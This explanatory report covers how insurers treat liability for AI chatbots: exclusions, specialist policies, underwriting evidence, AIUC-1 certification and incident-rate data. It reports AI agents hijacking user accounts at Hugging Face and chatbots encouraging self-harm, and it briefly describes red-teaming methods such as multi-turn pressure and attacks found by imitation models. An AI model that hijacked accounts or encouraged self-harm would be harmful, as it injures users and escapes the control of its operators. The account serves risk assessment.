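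The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion, intended for professional liability, directors' and officers' liability, and fiduciary liability policies. The exclusion, printed in full in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, removes cover for claims arising out of any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity". One clause excludes promises "made by a chatbot or virtual customer service agent", which describes Air Canada's case almost exactly. Other clauses exclude a company's failure to detect AI content from a third party or to have an adequate AI policy.

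This exclusion would remove the planning firm's best chance of cover. It would also apply to much simpler software than chatbots, since it defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A spam filter arguably fits that definition. The National Law Review article predicts disputes over it. The article comes from Hunton Andrews Kurth, a law firm that represents policyholders and so has an interest in finding the wording unclear. Its point is still fair, because a claims handler would struggle to tell AI from ordinary software.

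### What regulators have done with the filings

In most American states, insurers file new policy forms with a regulator before using them. PYMNTS, citing The Information, reports that state regulators approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI damages from general liability policies. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the insurers that made these requests.

Insuraviews, a company that tracks these filings, found that regulators had approved just over 41% of them and disapproved less than 1%, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* from Big “I”, a trade association of insurance agents. The rest were presumably pending, or in states where a form can take effect without a formal decision. Regulators that objected cited overly broad wording, poor definitions of generative AI, limits on the duty to defend, and conflicts with new state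 AI laws.

About 40% of the generative AI exclusions in that data were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a claim exceeds the main policy's limit. A deployer could easily miss the resulting gap in its cover. For example, a companion app company might have $1 million of general liability cover without an AI exclusion and $9 million of excess cover with one. It appears to have $10 million of insurance, but if its chatbot's behavior led to a $5 million claim, it would have to pay $4 million itself.

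Insurers don't necessarily use the exclusions they file. AIG told regulators that it had "no plans to implement" its proposed exclusions immediately, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO endorsements, did not know in July 2026 how many insurers were adopting them. It also quotes a coverage lawyer who expected rapid adoption but thought competition would hold some insurers back.

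By autumn there was better evidence that insurers were using the exclusions. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. A month later, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reported the ISO wording on thousands of general liability policies. The exclusions still apply to a small share of American businesses. In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions spreading through both general and professional liability, and reported that most clients had not checked.

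Competition, however, is pushing insurers towards broader cover, at least in cyber insurance. Global cyber rates fell 4% in the third quarter of 2026, the thirteenth quarterly fall in a row, and buyers have pushed for broader terms. But many insurers became more cautious after OpenAI's agents hijacked user accounts at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026). An executive at the cyber specialist Resilience expects AI amendments to keep changing "all the time". Deployers should therefore check their cover again at each renewal.

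### Cover written for AI

A small group of insurers and agents sells policies that explicitly cover AI risks. According to PYMNTS, standalone policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million, and premiums range from a few hundred dollars a year to several hundred thousand. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover "immaterial".

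| Product | Trigger | Harms named publicly | Reported limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla with Chaucer | Claim caused by an AI system's underperformance | Hallucination, drift, other departures from expected behavior | $25 million |
| AIUC | Claim caused by an AI agent's failure | Hallucination, intellectual property infringement, data leakage | $50 million |
| Testudo | Liability claim involving AI | Hallucination, among others | Not given |
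| HSB, for small businesses | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Munich Re aiSure | Model misses a guaranteed level of performance | Drift, discriminatory outputs | Set for each guarantee |

Armilla, AIUC and Testudo are managing general agents that sell standalone liability policies. Armilla launched its policy with the insurer Chaucer in April 2025. *Chaucer and Armilla AI launch AI liability insurance* (Cueto, 2025) describes cover, including legal defense, for American clients against claims worldwide. AIUC's policy depends on an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. Testudo, which bases its underwriting on records of AI lawsuits, began selling policies in January 2026.

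The word "underperformance" could leave some harms uncovered. A shop's bot that invents a discount is clearly not performing as the shop expected. But the lawsuits over companion chatbots challenge deliberate design choices, such as flattery. If a companion app behaves as its designers expected and a user is still harmed, the insurer can argue that the app didn't underperform. The final contract may well address this, but a buyer can't be sure of that from the product's description.

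Other insurers add AI cover to an existing policy by endorsement. Coalition does this for cyber insurance, and Vouch does it for technology companies' errors and omissions cover. This is often the easiest route for a deployer, but the insurer may learn little about the chatbot. Insurance Thought Leadership describes technology policies with AI endorsements priced on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, with no assessment of how the model behaves.

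Some endorsements cover very little. QBE's endorsement covers fines under the EU's AI Act only up to 2.5% of the policy limit, which is $25,000 on a $1 million policy. Chubb covers certain AI incidents but not those that could affect many customers at once.

The planning firm is perhaps closest to the customer HSB, part of Munich Re, had in mind when it launched AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026. Before relying on an AI policy, the firm should check whether the insurer is "admitted", meaning licensed by the state. Several of the new AI policies come from the surplus lines market, where insurers have more freedom over wording and price. If one of those insurers fails, state guaranty funds generally don't pay its claims.

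### Performance guarantees and test scores

Munich Re has sold aiSure since 2018. Unlike liability insurance, it covers what an AI vendor owes under a performance guarantee to its customers. Suppose a vendor guarantees that its chatbot will answer 95% of a bank's billing questions correctly and promises to refund $50,000 if it doesn't. If the chatbot scores 91% on an agreed test, the vendor owes the refund and Munich Re covers the cost.

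An accuracy guarantee helps a bank that paid for a poor chatbot, but it does little for someone the chatbot harms. If the guaranteed accuracy is 95%, a bot that answers 2 million questions a year can get 100,000 wrong without breaching the guarantee. One reply that contributes to a death would lower the bot's accuracy for the year by 0.00005 percentage points.

Some crop and storm policies, called parametric policies, pay a fixed amount when an agreed measurement, such as rainfall at a weather station, crosses a threshold, so nobody has to investigate the loss. Liability insurance could use a chatbot's test score as the trigger, but according to Insurance Thought Leadership, a hallucination rate depends on the questions in the test, the evaluator, the model version and the business setting. The evaluator may also be the insurer, which has an interest in the result.

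A policy that pays based on a test score can also pay by chance. Suppose it pays whenever a chatbot gives false answers to more than 3% of 1,000 test questions, and the bot's true rate is a steady 2.5%. Any one test has about a 13% chance of triggering a payment just because of which questions were chosen. With independent tests every month, the chance of at least one such payment in a year is above 80%. A larger test would reduce this error, but the deployer could still affect the score by changing the bot's instructions.

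Even a perfectly accurate score would be a poor measure of what the deployer owes. The rate of harmful behavior could double without anyone suing, or stay the same in a year with a $5 million claim. A performance guarantee avoids this problem because the loss it covers is the missed score itself. For liability insurance, the score is more useful as evidence before the policy is sold than as a trigger for payment afterwards.

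### What the coverage survey measured

The survey by Leung and colleagues is the broadest attempt so far to map this market. It compares 55 AI threats with a combined 26 products, older types of insurance and exclusions, for a total of 1,430 combinations. Three people independently coded each combination as affirmative, silent, excluded or without a public position, using AI models to help find and check sources. They discussed disagreements and chose the more cautious code if they still could not agree.

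| Code | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No public position | 969 | – |

The survey coded public descriptions, not contracts or paid claims, so the first row does not show that insurance covers about half of AI risk. If a product's web page named hallucination, the coders marked it as affirmative, even though the contract might contain conditions that defeat most claims. Leung and colleagues therefore call their affirmative figures an upper bound.

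The counts also give every threat the same weight. Many of the 55 threats concern hacking or AI agents, and some overlap heavily, such as direct and indirect prompt injection (hiding instructions to a model in its input). None is specifically about a chatbot encouraging self-harm or delusion, so the survey doesn't establish whether insurers cover the harms behind the most serious chatbot lawsuits.

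The survey probably understates the exclusions too. The coders marked the ISO endorsements as excluding only three threats because they counted only what the published wording directly captured. They acknowledge that a literal reading of "arising out of" would exclude many more. The survey is most useful to the planning firm as a list of policies to ask about. The coders marked eight products as covering hallucination, but whether an ordinary professional liability policy would cover it still depends on the policy's wording.

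### The developers' own insurance

Developers face the same claims on a much larger scale. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only sixty claims of $5 million each, including defense costs, and would be far too little for a series of multibillion-dollar lawsuits.

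According to the same report, OpenAI had considered self-insurance, which means setting money aside for its own losses. It had also discussed a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A captive can manage those savings and buy reinsurance, but it doesn't spread the developer's losses across other companies as an ordinary insurer does. If claims exceed the captive's money and reinsurance, the developer has to pay the rest.

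Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its planned sale of shares that its insurance might not be enough to cover the harm an AI incident could cause, and that there might be no single insurer able to cover a catastrophe, as Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). Companies have legal reasons to list every risk in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence that such a loss is likely.

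Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that, according to the prospectus, insurance did not fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The case was not about harmful conversations, but it shows that a developer's liabilities can exceed its cover. The prospectus also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are especially hard to insure because they have no maximum loss.

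Some insurers won't cover large language models, the type of model behind most chatbots, at any price. Mosaic, which sells specialist cover for AI-enhanced software, told the Financial Times that their outputs were too unpredictable and called them "a black box". Opacity alone is a weak reason to refuse cover. Insurers can't observe a surgeon's reasoning either, but they can use decades of malpractice claims to price the risk. They have no comparable record for chatbots.

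## What an underwriter should ask for before quoting

Without a long record of claims, an underwriter has to price the risk from evidence about the chatbot and the people who run it. Most insurers still rely mainly on revenue, headcount and a questionnaire. Two firms of the same size could give identical answers even if one firm's chatbot only gives customers its opening hours and the other's discusses clients' pensions.

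Trout and colleagues criticize questionnaires because they capture a firm's practices only once a year and tend to collect yes-or-no answers. A firm that blocks a list of swear words and a firm with a carefully tested medical filter can both truthfully say that they filter their chatbot's replies. Underwriters may also be too trusting. In one survey that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so together they are only weak evidence that underwriters are too trusting.

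### The evidence file

The table lists what an underwriter should ask for and which part of the price each item informs. "Management" means how well the deployer runs the chatbot, which affects both frequency and severity but is hard to quantify.

| Item | Mainly informs | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation volume and user groups | Exposure, severity | Conversations a month, their length, share of users who are minors or unwell |
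| Purpose and sector | Frequency, severity | What a user might do because of an answer |
| Model version and update policy | Frequency, management | Exact version, who can change it, whether tests come first |
| System prompt and retrieval sources | Frequency | Gaps in the instructions, outdated documents |
| Filters | Frequency | What they block and how often they miss |
| Handoff to humans | Severity | What triggers it, and whether anyone is on duty |
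| Evaluation results | Frequency | Failure rate in ordinary conversations |
| Red-team reports | Severity | The worst replies, and how hard testers worked to get them |
| Complaint and near-miss logs | Frequency, management | What the chatbot said and what the company fixed |
| Named responsible staff | Management | Their knowledge and their power to stop a launch |

Suppose the financial planning firm whose chatbot gave bad advice about a retirement account now applies for AI cover and reports 30,000 conversations a year. That is its exposure, but the underwriter also needs to know who is asking and about what. A question about early withdrawals is much more likely to lead to a claim than one about office hours.

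The system prompt is the deployer's standing instructions to the model, and retrieval sources are the documents the chatbot searches before it answers. An underwriter can sometimes find a problem just by reading the prompt and these documents. For example, American tax law lets certain public safety workers who leave their jobs at 50 or later take money from a retirement plan without the 10% penalty. If a page in the firm's documents describes this exception without making clear who it covers, the chatbot could easily tell a 52-year-old accountant that she qualifies.

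A handoff passes the conversation to a person, and its value depends on practical details. Offering a distressed user a human at 2 a.m. does little good if the staff arrive at nine. Trout and colleagues suggest asking how often staff override the system. Overrides at least show that someone is reading its replies.

They also think that facts about the responsible staff may be among the most useful an underwriter can gather. They would ask who manages AI risk, what powers that person has, and whether he or she can explain the chatbot's main safeguards. The underwriter can learn this in a half-hour call. The idea is sensible, but there are too few insurance claims to show that deployers with knowledgeable staff file fewer.

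Logs are more useful if the deployer sorts them consistently. In July 2026, AIUC submitted its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The submission recommends recording the source of each failure, its consequence, how long it took to detect and which safeguard limited the loss. It recommends the same for near misses, such as a wrong answer that an employee corrected before the client acted on it. It also warns that the reasoning a model displays may not match the steps it took. For the bad retirement advice, the underwriter should ask for the reply and the page the chatbot retrieved, and give little weight to the model's explanation.

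### Benchmarks, evaluations and red-teaming

Applicants may describe very different tests as "safety testing". One is a benchmark, a standard set of questions that gives comparable scores for many models. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025), for example, covers twelve kinds of hazard, including suicide and self-harm. A good score gives some reassurance about the underlying model but very little about the planning firm's chatbot, because nobody ran the benchmark with the firm's instructions and documents. Trout and colleagues consider benchmarks useful for sorting applicants and spotting trends, but less useful for pricing a particular deployment.

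An evaluation tests the deployed chatbot on the kind of conversations it will have. For the planning firm, a tester might take 1,000 questions from real clients, remove the personal details, put the questions to the chatbot and have a qualified planner mark the answers. The share of seriously wrong answers is the best available starting point for estimating claim frequency, but converting it into a number of claims takes several more steps.

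In red-teaming, testers try to make the chatbot misbehave. One might pose as a desperate client and press it over twenty messages to recommend putting all her savings into a single stock. Long attempts matter because, as Trout and colleagues note, a chatbot that refuses firmly at the first message often refuses less firmly by the tenth. The worst replies help the underwriter estimate how severe the harm could be. The share of attacks that succeed is a poor guide to how often harm will occur, since few clients will try persistently to get bad advice.

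This division works less well for a companion app. A lonely teenager who talks about death for three hours isn't attacking the chatbot, but the conversation may look more like a red-team script than an ordinary evaluation. An evaluation of a companion app has to include long conversations with distressed users, because those are the most likely to end in a lawsuit.

Whatever the kind of test, the underwriter can use the report only if it states:

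- how many conversations the tester ran and where the questions came from, since questions written from the company's own documents are usually tidier than customers' questions;
- the conditions, including whether the deployer's instructions, documents and filters were all active;
- the number of turns, meaning messages and replies, in each conversation;
- who or what graded the replies, and how often the grader was wrong;
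- the exact model version and the date.

An underwriter should look especially closely at how answers were graded, because the grader is often another language model. If it wrongly marks 2% of good answers as bad, a flawless chatbot will appear to fail 2% of the time.

### A test of a road-safety chatbot

The AI Verify Foundation, a Singapore organization that promotes AI testing, has published an unusually detailed account of one such test. The chatbot, deployed by an insurer on a public website, gives advice on safe driving based on a document of about 200 pages. It accepts messages of up to 300 characters and stops answering after ten in a row. The tester, Verify AI, is a separate firm from the foundation despite the similar name. It could only send messages and read the replies, and the insurer did not tell it which model the chatbot used or what filters were in place.

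Verify AI split the document into passages, had a language model write questions about them, and checked whether each of the chatbot's answers matched the passage in meaning and cited the right source. It used 10,000 ordinary queries, 100,000 driving queries that went beyond what the document might cover (into general traffic law, for instance), and 50,000 hostile queries. For the hostile queries, the firm trained models to imitate the chatbot and used them to find the attacks most likely to work on the real one. Language models graded nearly all the replies, and people checked the grading.

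The tester found frequent hallucinations but had trouble confirming them, because it couldn't see which passages the chatbot had retrieved. The chatbot also refused to answer many reasonable safety questions, and these refusals made up a good part of its apparent errors. An underwriter would want refusals counted separately from wrong answers, because a wrong answer about braking distances might cause a crash, while a refusal only annoys the driver.

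An underwriter would need more than the published account to give a quote. The account gives the sample sizes and explains the grading, but omits the failure rates, the grader's error rate, the model version and the number of turns per conversation. The insurer presumably received a fuller report, but an underwriter would still need the results for each group of queries. Only one query in sixteen was ordinary, so a single failure rate for all 160,000 would depend mostly on how many hard questions the tester chose to ask.

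The ten-message limit also makes this chatbot much easier to test than a companion app. Users can't grow attached to it over months of conversation, so the tester could reasonably concentrate on single answers and short exchanges.

The test took about 38 hours of the tester's time and 8 hours of the deployer's, and cost less than £1,000 in model fees. At an assumed $150 an hour, the tester's time alone would cost $5,700, nearly three times the $2,000 of fixed expenses in the earlier example of a shop's premium. An insurer could absorb that cost when covering a companion app but not when covering a small shop.

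Small deployers will need a cheaper assessment. According to Trout and colleagues, cyber insurers now use automated scans that assess an applicant's security from outside in minutes. An insurer could similarly send a few hundred questions through a shop's public chat window, with the shop's permission. The insurer would learn less than with full access, so Trout and colleagues recommend meaningfully lower premiums for applicants who give evaluators deeper access.

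### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1, the standard behind AIUC's insurance, is the closest thing to a ready-made version of this file. It covers AI agents in general, including many risks unrelated to conversation, such as stolen passwords. The requirements below matter most for behavioral risk. They come from the July 2026 release that AIUC attached to its submission.

| Subject | What the standard asks for |
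|---|---|
| Harmful output | Safeguards against high-risk advice, offensive content, bias, deception and similar failures; outside tests at least every three months |
| Hallucination | Safeguards such as fact-checking and citations; outside tests at least every three months |
| Answers outside the chatbot's purpose | Detection and blocking; outside tests at least every three months |
| Failure plans | Written plans, with named owners, for harmful output and for false answers that cost customers substantial sums |
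| Changes to the system | A list of changes that need approval, with a named person accountable for each |
| Records | Logs detailed enough to investigate an incident |

AIUC-1 certification starts with choosing which systems to assess. Schellman, the first firm that AIUC accredited as an auditor, says that AIUC then looks for gaps, helps the applicant close them and runs the technical tests before the independent audit. AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate. The process typically takes four to eight weeks. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a company that sells a customer-service bot, a certificate lasts twelve months, and the holder must repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep it.

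The score a chatbot needs in those tests is harder to establish. Trout and colleagues say the standard differs from others in requiring applicants to meet set benchmarks, but the published requirements contain no pass mark for hallucination or harmful output. The nearest thing is a 10% shift in test performance, given as an example of when a change needs approval. A copy of the evidence rules, myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, lists the method, findings and repairs among the things a report must cover, but not the sample size, number of turns or grader's error rate. An underwriter should ask for the full test report as well as the certificate, because a chatbot that barely passed would hold the same certificate as one that did far better.

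The standard also barely addresses the harms behind the most expensive lawsuits. Its requirements don't mention suicide, self-harm or children. They do cover "high-risk advice", and a deployer can add its own risks for testing. But human review of high-risk replies is optional, so a certified chatbot may have nobody watching for users in crisis. These gaps are understandable in a standard for businesses that buy software, but they make it a weak basis for insuring a companion app.

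The companies that have earned the certificate fit that pattern. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents to other businesses, was the first to get insurance backed by the standard. The certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks. Bramwell's *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) reports that in November 2026 BlackLine became the first certified platform for AI agents in financial operations.

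The AICPA, the American accountants' body, has also partnered with AIUC on a certification of AI business risk (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The British standards organization BSI now offers certification as well (BSI, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*).

A vendor's certificate doesn't show how a deployer has set up the product. Two clinics might buy the same certified voice agent, and one might give it careless instructions about dosage. AIUC acknowledges in its submission that a provider's certificates don't by themselves show that a particular use has the right settings and controls.

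ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization, instead certifies how a company manages AI, including whether it has defined and documented its testing. It doesn't mention hallucinations, and a company could meet it with a chatbot that hallucinates often. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, is voluntary guidance with no certificate. Its supplement on generative AI names hallucination and recommends ways to measure and reduce it, but sets no required level. An underwriter can treat either as evidence of how a company manages AI. Both take several years to change, while AIUC revises its standard, AIUC-1, every quarter. Trout and colleagues concede that this makes AIUC-1 more burdensome and somewhat hard to keep up with.

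### Why a complete file can still be wrong

Applicants can give false answers in good faith. A shop owner whose chatbot came with the website software may say the business doesn't use generative AI. A manager may believe staff review every dangerous reply, when the filter flags only swear words. Asking for an example usually works better than asking for a yes or no. A manager who says the chatbot hands distressed users to a person should be able to show the record of the last time it did.

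The chatbot may also have changed since it was tested. Verify AI ran its tests in a staging environment, a private copy of the system, and never learned which model it was testing. If the insurer had changed the model a week later, no one could have told from the results. AIUC lists changes that should prompt a new assessment, including a new model version, new instructions, new retrieval sources and a new group of customers. The last is easy to miss because it can change the risk without any change to the software, as when a homework helper opens to younger children.

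An underwriter can compare the chatbot version listed in the test report with the one in its recent logs, then repeat a few dozen of the test questions on the live system. If the answers are very different from the original ones, the underwriter has reason to ask for a new test. These checks only cover the chatbot as it is on the day of the quote, so the policy needs separate terms for later changes.

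The hardest problem is that applicants usually choose and pay their evaluators. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out that applicants pick their own auditor, that auditors compete for repeat business, and that the applicant decides what counts as the "agent" being assessed. Above all, AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings.

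AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on lax certificates, because claims against certified companies would hurt their own insurance business. One of them, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". How strong those incentives are depends on who pays the claims. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), AIUC earns commission on a partner insurer's policies, some of which depends on results, and doesn't carry the full underwriting risk. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it has its own interest in the subject. If it is right, though, AIUC would lose some commission in a bad year and the insurer would pay most of the claims.

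The same interest affects the literature. AIUC staff led the July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues, the fullest account of how to underwrite AI from test results. The report discloses the conflict, and its many co-authors include people from insurers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its argument for testing the deployed system doesn't depend on AIUC's authority, since the road-safety case shows both that such tests are feasible and what they can miss. Its comparison of AIUC-1 with rival standards calls for more caution, particularly on pass marks that outsiders can't check in the published text.

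Even an honest evaluator may have done less than the applicant implies. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes confirming that a developer's own tests were sound from testing the system again by independent methods. If the planning firm never tested questions about early withdrawals, a reviewer who only confirms its work could approve the tests and miss the error that led to the claim.

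The insurer has the best reason to want an accurate test because it will pay the claims. It can choose the evaluator and recover the fee through the premium. If that costs too much, it can write a small set of its own test questions, change them often, and keep them secret from the applicant and the certifier.

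## What incident records can and cannot show

Underwriters can learn from tests how a chatbot can fail, and would naturally turn to records of past incidents to find out how often chatbots fail in use. Road-safety analysts use a rate of this kind, deaths per mile driven. A similar rate for chatbots requires a count of harmful incidents and a measure of how much people use chatbots, neither of which is easy to get.

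### Counting incidents and counting use

The best-known public source is the AI Incident Database, which collects news stories and combines reports of the same event into one entry. It recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to Globaia, which cites Stanford's AI Index. Many of these incidents are unrelated to chatbot conversations. In a roundup for early 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) described deepfake scams as prominent and noted a cluster of incidents involving AI agents.

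The mix of incidents matters because the rarer types can be the expensive ones. Erin Kenneally, whose company plans to sell evidence to underwriters, classified 357 public incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that she found harmful outputs were a small share of all incidents but a disproportionately large share of the confirmed extreme ones. The total number of incidents could therefore fall while harmful outputs, the type that matters for a companion app, increased.

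Lawsuits are closer to what an insurer pays for, but their number depends heavily on what counts as an AI lawsuit. Trout and colleagues cite about 800 AI-related suits by American consumers in 2025. For their own analysis, they searched a George Washington University database for cases involving generative AI and found 173 filed over three years. Their search terms included the names of training datasets, so the 173 cases include copyright disputes as well as wrongful death claims.

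Companies also publish some figures, such as the number of accounts they ban. Insurers' private claims files would be better than any of these, since they record what each incident cost. American law allows insurers to pool their claims data, but each insurer hopes its own data will give it an edge in pricing. Trout and colleagues think this is shortsighted, because data about a fast-changing technology soon loses its value.

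The choice of denominator can change whether incidents seem to be getting rarer. Suppose a chatbot's recorded incidents rise from 10 to 20 in a year, while its users double, its messages grow sixfold and the tokens it processes grow fiftyfold. (A token is a fragment of text, often a short word.) Incidents per user haven't changed, but incidents per message have fallen by two thirds and incidents per token by 96%.

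Tokens are probably a worse measure of exposure to behavioral risk than users, conversations or messages, because newer models produce long stretches of reasoning that users may never read. Counting users understates heavy use, since someone who asks one question a month counts the same as someone who talks to a companion app every night. Counting conversations or messages is usually better, though they too vary in risk.

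### Incidents per unit of use, 2023 to 2025

Trout and colleagues have tried to build something like deaths per mile from public data. Their incident index averages four series:

- generative AI incidents in the AI Incident Database;
- lawsuits in the George Washington University database;
- OpenAI's figures for complaints, content moderation and reports of child sexual abuse material;
- Anthropic's figures for banned accounts and reports of such material.

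Their usage index averages ChatGPT's weekly users, Gemini's monthly users, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed across the industry, and business spending on model access. They count business spending twice to balance the other four series, which mostly reflect consumer use. Both indexes start at 1 in 2023.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. Their average growth over two years was 94% and 339% a year, rounded in the source to 100% and 350%. Dividing 3.77 by 19.26 gives 0.196, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The rounded rates give nearly the same result. Growth of 350% a year means multiplying by 4.5 each year, so usage grows 20.25-fold in two years while incidents grow 4-fold, a ratio of 0.198.

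To see whether the result depended on any one source, they recalculated the ratio with each series removed in turn. It fell every time, to between 11.2% and 30.9% of its 2023 level. They then removed every possible pair, and the ratio fell in 35 of the 36 cases. The exception left out both the incident database and the lawsuits. Only the companies' own disclosures remained in the numerator, with hardly any data for 2023, and the incident index rose to 145.8. They reasonably attribute this rise to the missing data.

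However, the published numbers don't quite fit the published method. If four series average 3.77, removing one can raise the average to at most about 5.03, and only if that series is zero. Yet the incident index reaches 5.94 without the incident database. The usage index has a similar inconsistency. Several series have no base-year figure, and the way those gaps were handled may explain the difference. These inconsistencies don't affect the direction of the result, because database incidents only about doubled and lawsuits about tripled while usage grew far more. But the 80% figure is less reliable than the sensitivity tests suggest.

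The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement than the main index. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about 12%, whereas the main index implies an average fall of about 56% a year. Trout and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have been getting better at finding violations, which would hide a real improvement. That is plausible, but it means this series partly measures how well OpenAI detects violations. The researchers also had to exclude a 2024 bulk removal of shared links, which followed a policy change and made up over 80% of that year's moderation actions.

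A bigger problem is that recorded incidents can't easily keep up with usage. Newsrooms did not become 20 times larger between 2023 and 2025, so a count based on news stories would have lagged behind usage even if chatbots had not improved. An 80% fall in the share of incidents that reach the record would alone account for the whole decline in the incident rate. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting heavily outweighs the effect of greater press interest in AI. If so, the record exaggerates the improvement.

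The disclosures, by contrast, inflate the incident count because they include harms that the companies prevented, for example by banning an account. Trout and colleagues conclude only that usage is rising substantially faster than incidents, and they note that three yearly data points are too few for a statistical trend.

Chatbots have probably become more reliable in ordinary use, since published benchmarks also show improvement. But this index does not justify cutting a companion app's expected claim frequency by 80%. Its numerator includes copyright suits and banned accounts, and its denominator gives the most weight to business spending, much of which is unrelated to companionship. A deployer whose incident rate fell by 80% while its usage grew 20-fold would also still have four times as many incidents as before.

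### What OpenAI's distress figures measure

Companies can see far more than reporters can. The earlier figure of 1.2 million suicidal users a week is based on an estimate in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which also covers psychosis and emotional attachment. The last column applies OpenAI's percentages to about 800 million weekly users, as the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* did for the first two rows.

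| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. The share of messages in the first row is also based on a broader definition, which includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

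These figures describe the people who talk to ChatGPT. A user who writes that she plans to kill herself counts toward the 0.15% whether the chatbot refers her to a crisis line or encourages the plan. An insurer faces a claim only if the chatbot also replies badly, the reply contributes to an injury, and someone sues. The estimates cover none of those steps. The third row comes closest to measuring harm caused by the product, since the attachment is to ChatGPT itself, but some of these users may have been isolated long before they tried it.

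OpenAI did publish separate figures on replies. It estimated that, in conversations about suicide and self-harm, an update had led to a 65% cut in the rate of replies that fell short of the company's standards, but it did not give the rate itself. A 65% cut could take the rate from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the difference would matter greatly to an underwriter.

It also reported that the new model met its standards in 91% of a set of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. The company chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, so the remaining 9% can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million suicidal users ChatGPT mishandles each week. The grading is also uncertain, because clinicians who judged whether replies were acceptable agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

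Even the count of distressed users is uncertain, because the signs are rare and the detector makes mistakes. Suppose that 0.05% of users show signs of suicidal planning, and that the detector catches all of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. Unless the company corrected for those errors, it would report about 0.15%, three times the true figure. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives, and warns that its estimates may change materially and that later measurements may not be comparable. A lower figure in a later year therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that fewer users were in distress.

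The estimates are still useful for measuring exposure. A general-purpose assistant with 200,000 weekly users would have about 300 people a week showing signs of suicidal planning if its users resembled ChatGPT's. A shop's bot would presumably have far fewer, and a companion app for lonely teenagers could have many more. The underwriter should ask applicants for their own figure and how they measured it.

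### How the records mislead

Much of what enters the public incident databases depends on press attention. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told TIME that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny, and that journalists cover only some of what happens. The OECD also builds its incident monitor from news reports, and its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) describes attention shifting between subjects such as child safety, privacy and cyberattacks. A jump in recorded companion-app incidents might occur because one well-publicized lawsuit led reporters to look for similar cases.

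Lawsuits also arrive late. If usage multiplies by 4.5 every year and people typically sue a year after they are harmed, dividing this year's lawsuits by this year's conversations gives a rate 4.5 times too low. A steady delay doesn't by itself make the rate appear to fall, but an underwriter who ignored it would charge for less than a quarter of the expected claims.

The records also usually omit financial losses. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database that would include estimated losses, the type of harm and the model involved. Without loss figures, an invented discount and a death each count as one incident. Court files don't supply the missing figures, because companies settle many of the serious cases on confidential terms.

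Harm that never leads to a lawsuit is often missing from the other records too. The client who got bad advice about her retirement account would not appear in any of the incident index's four series unless she sued or talked to a reporter. She might not know that the chatbot was to blame until a tax bill arrived, because a chatbot giving wrong answers in fluent English, unlike a crashed website, appears to be working normally.

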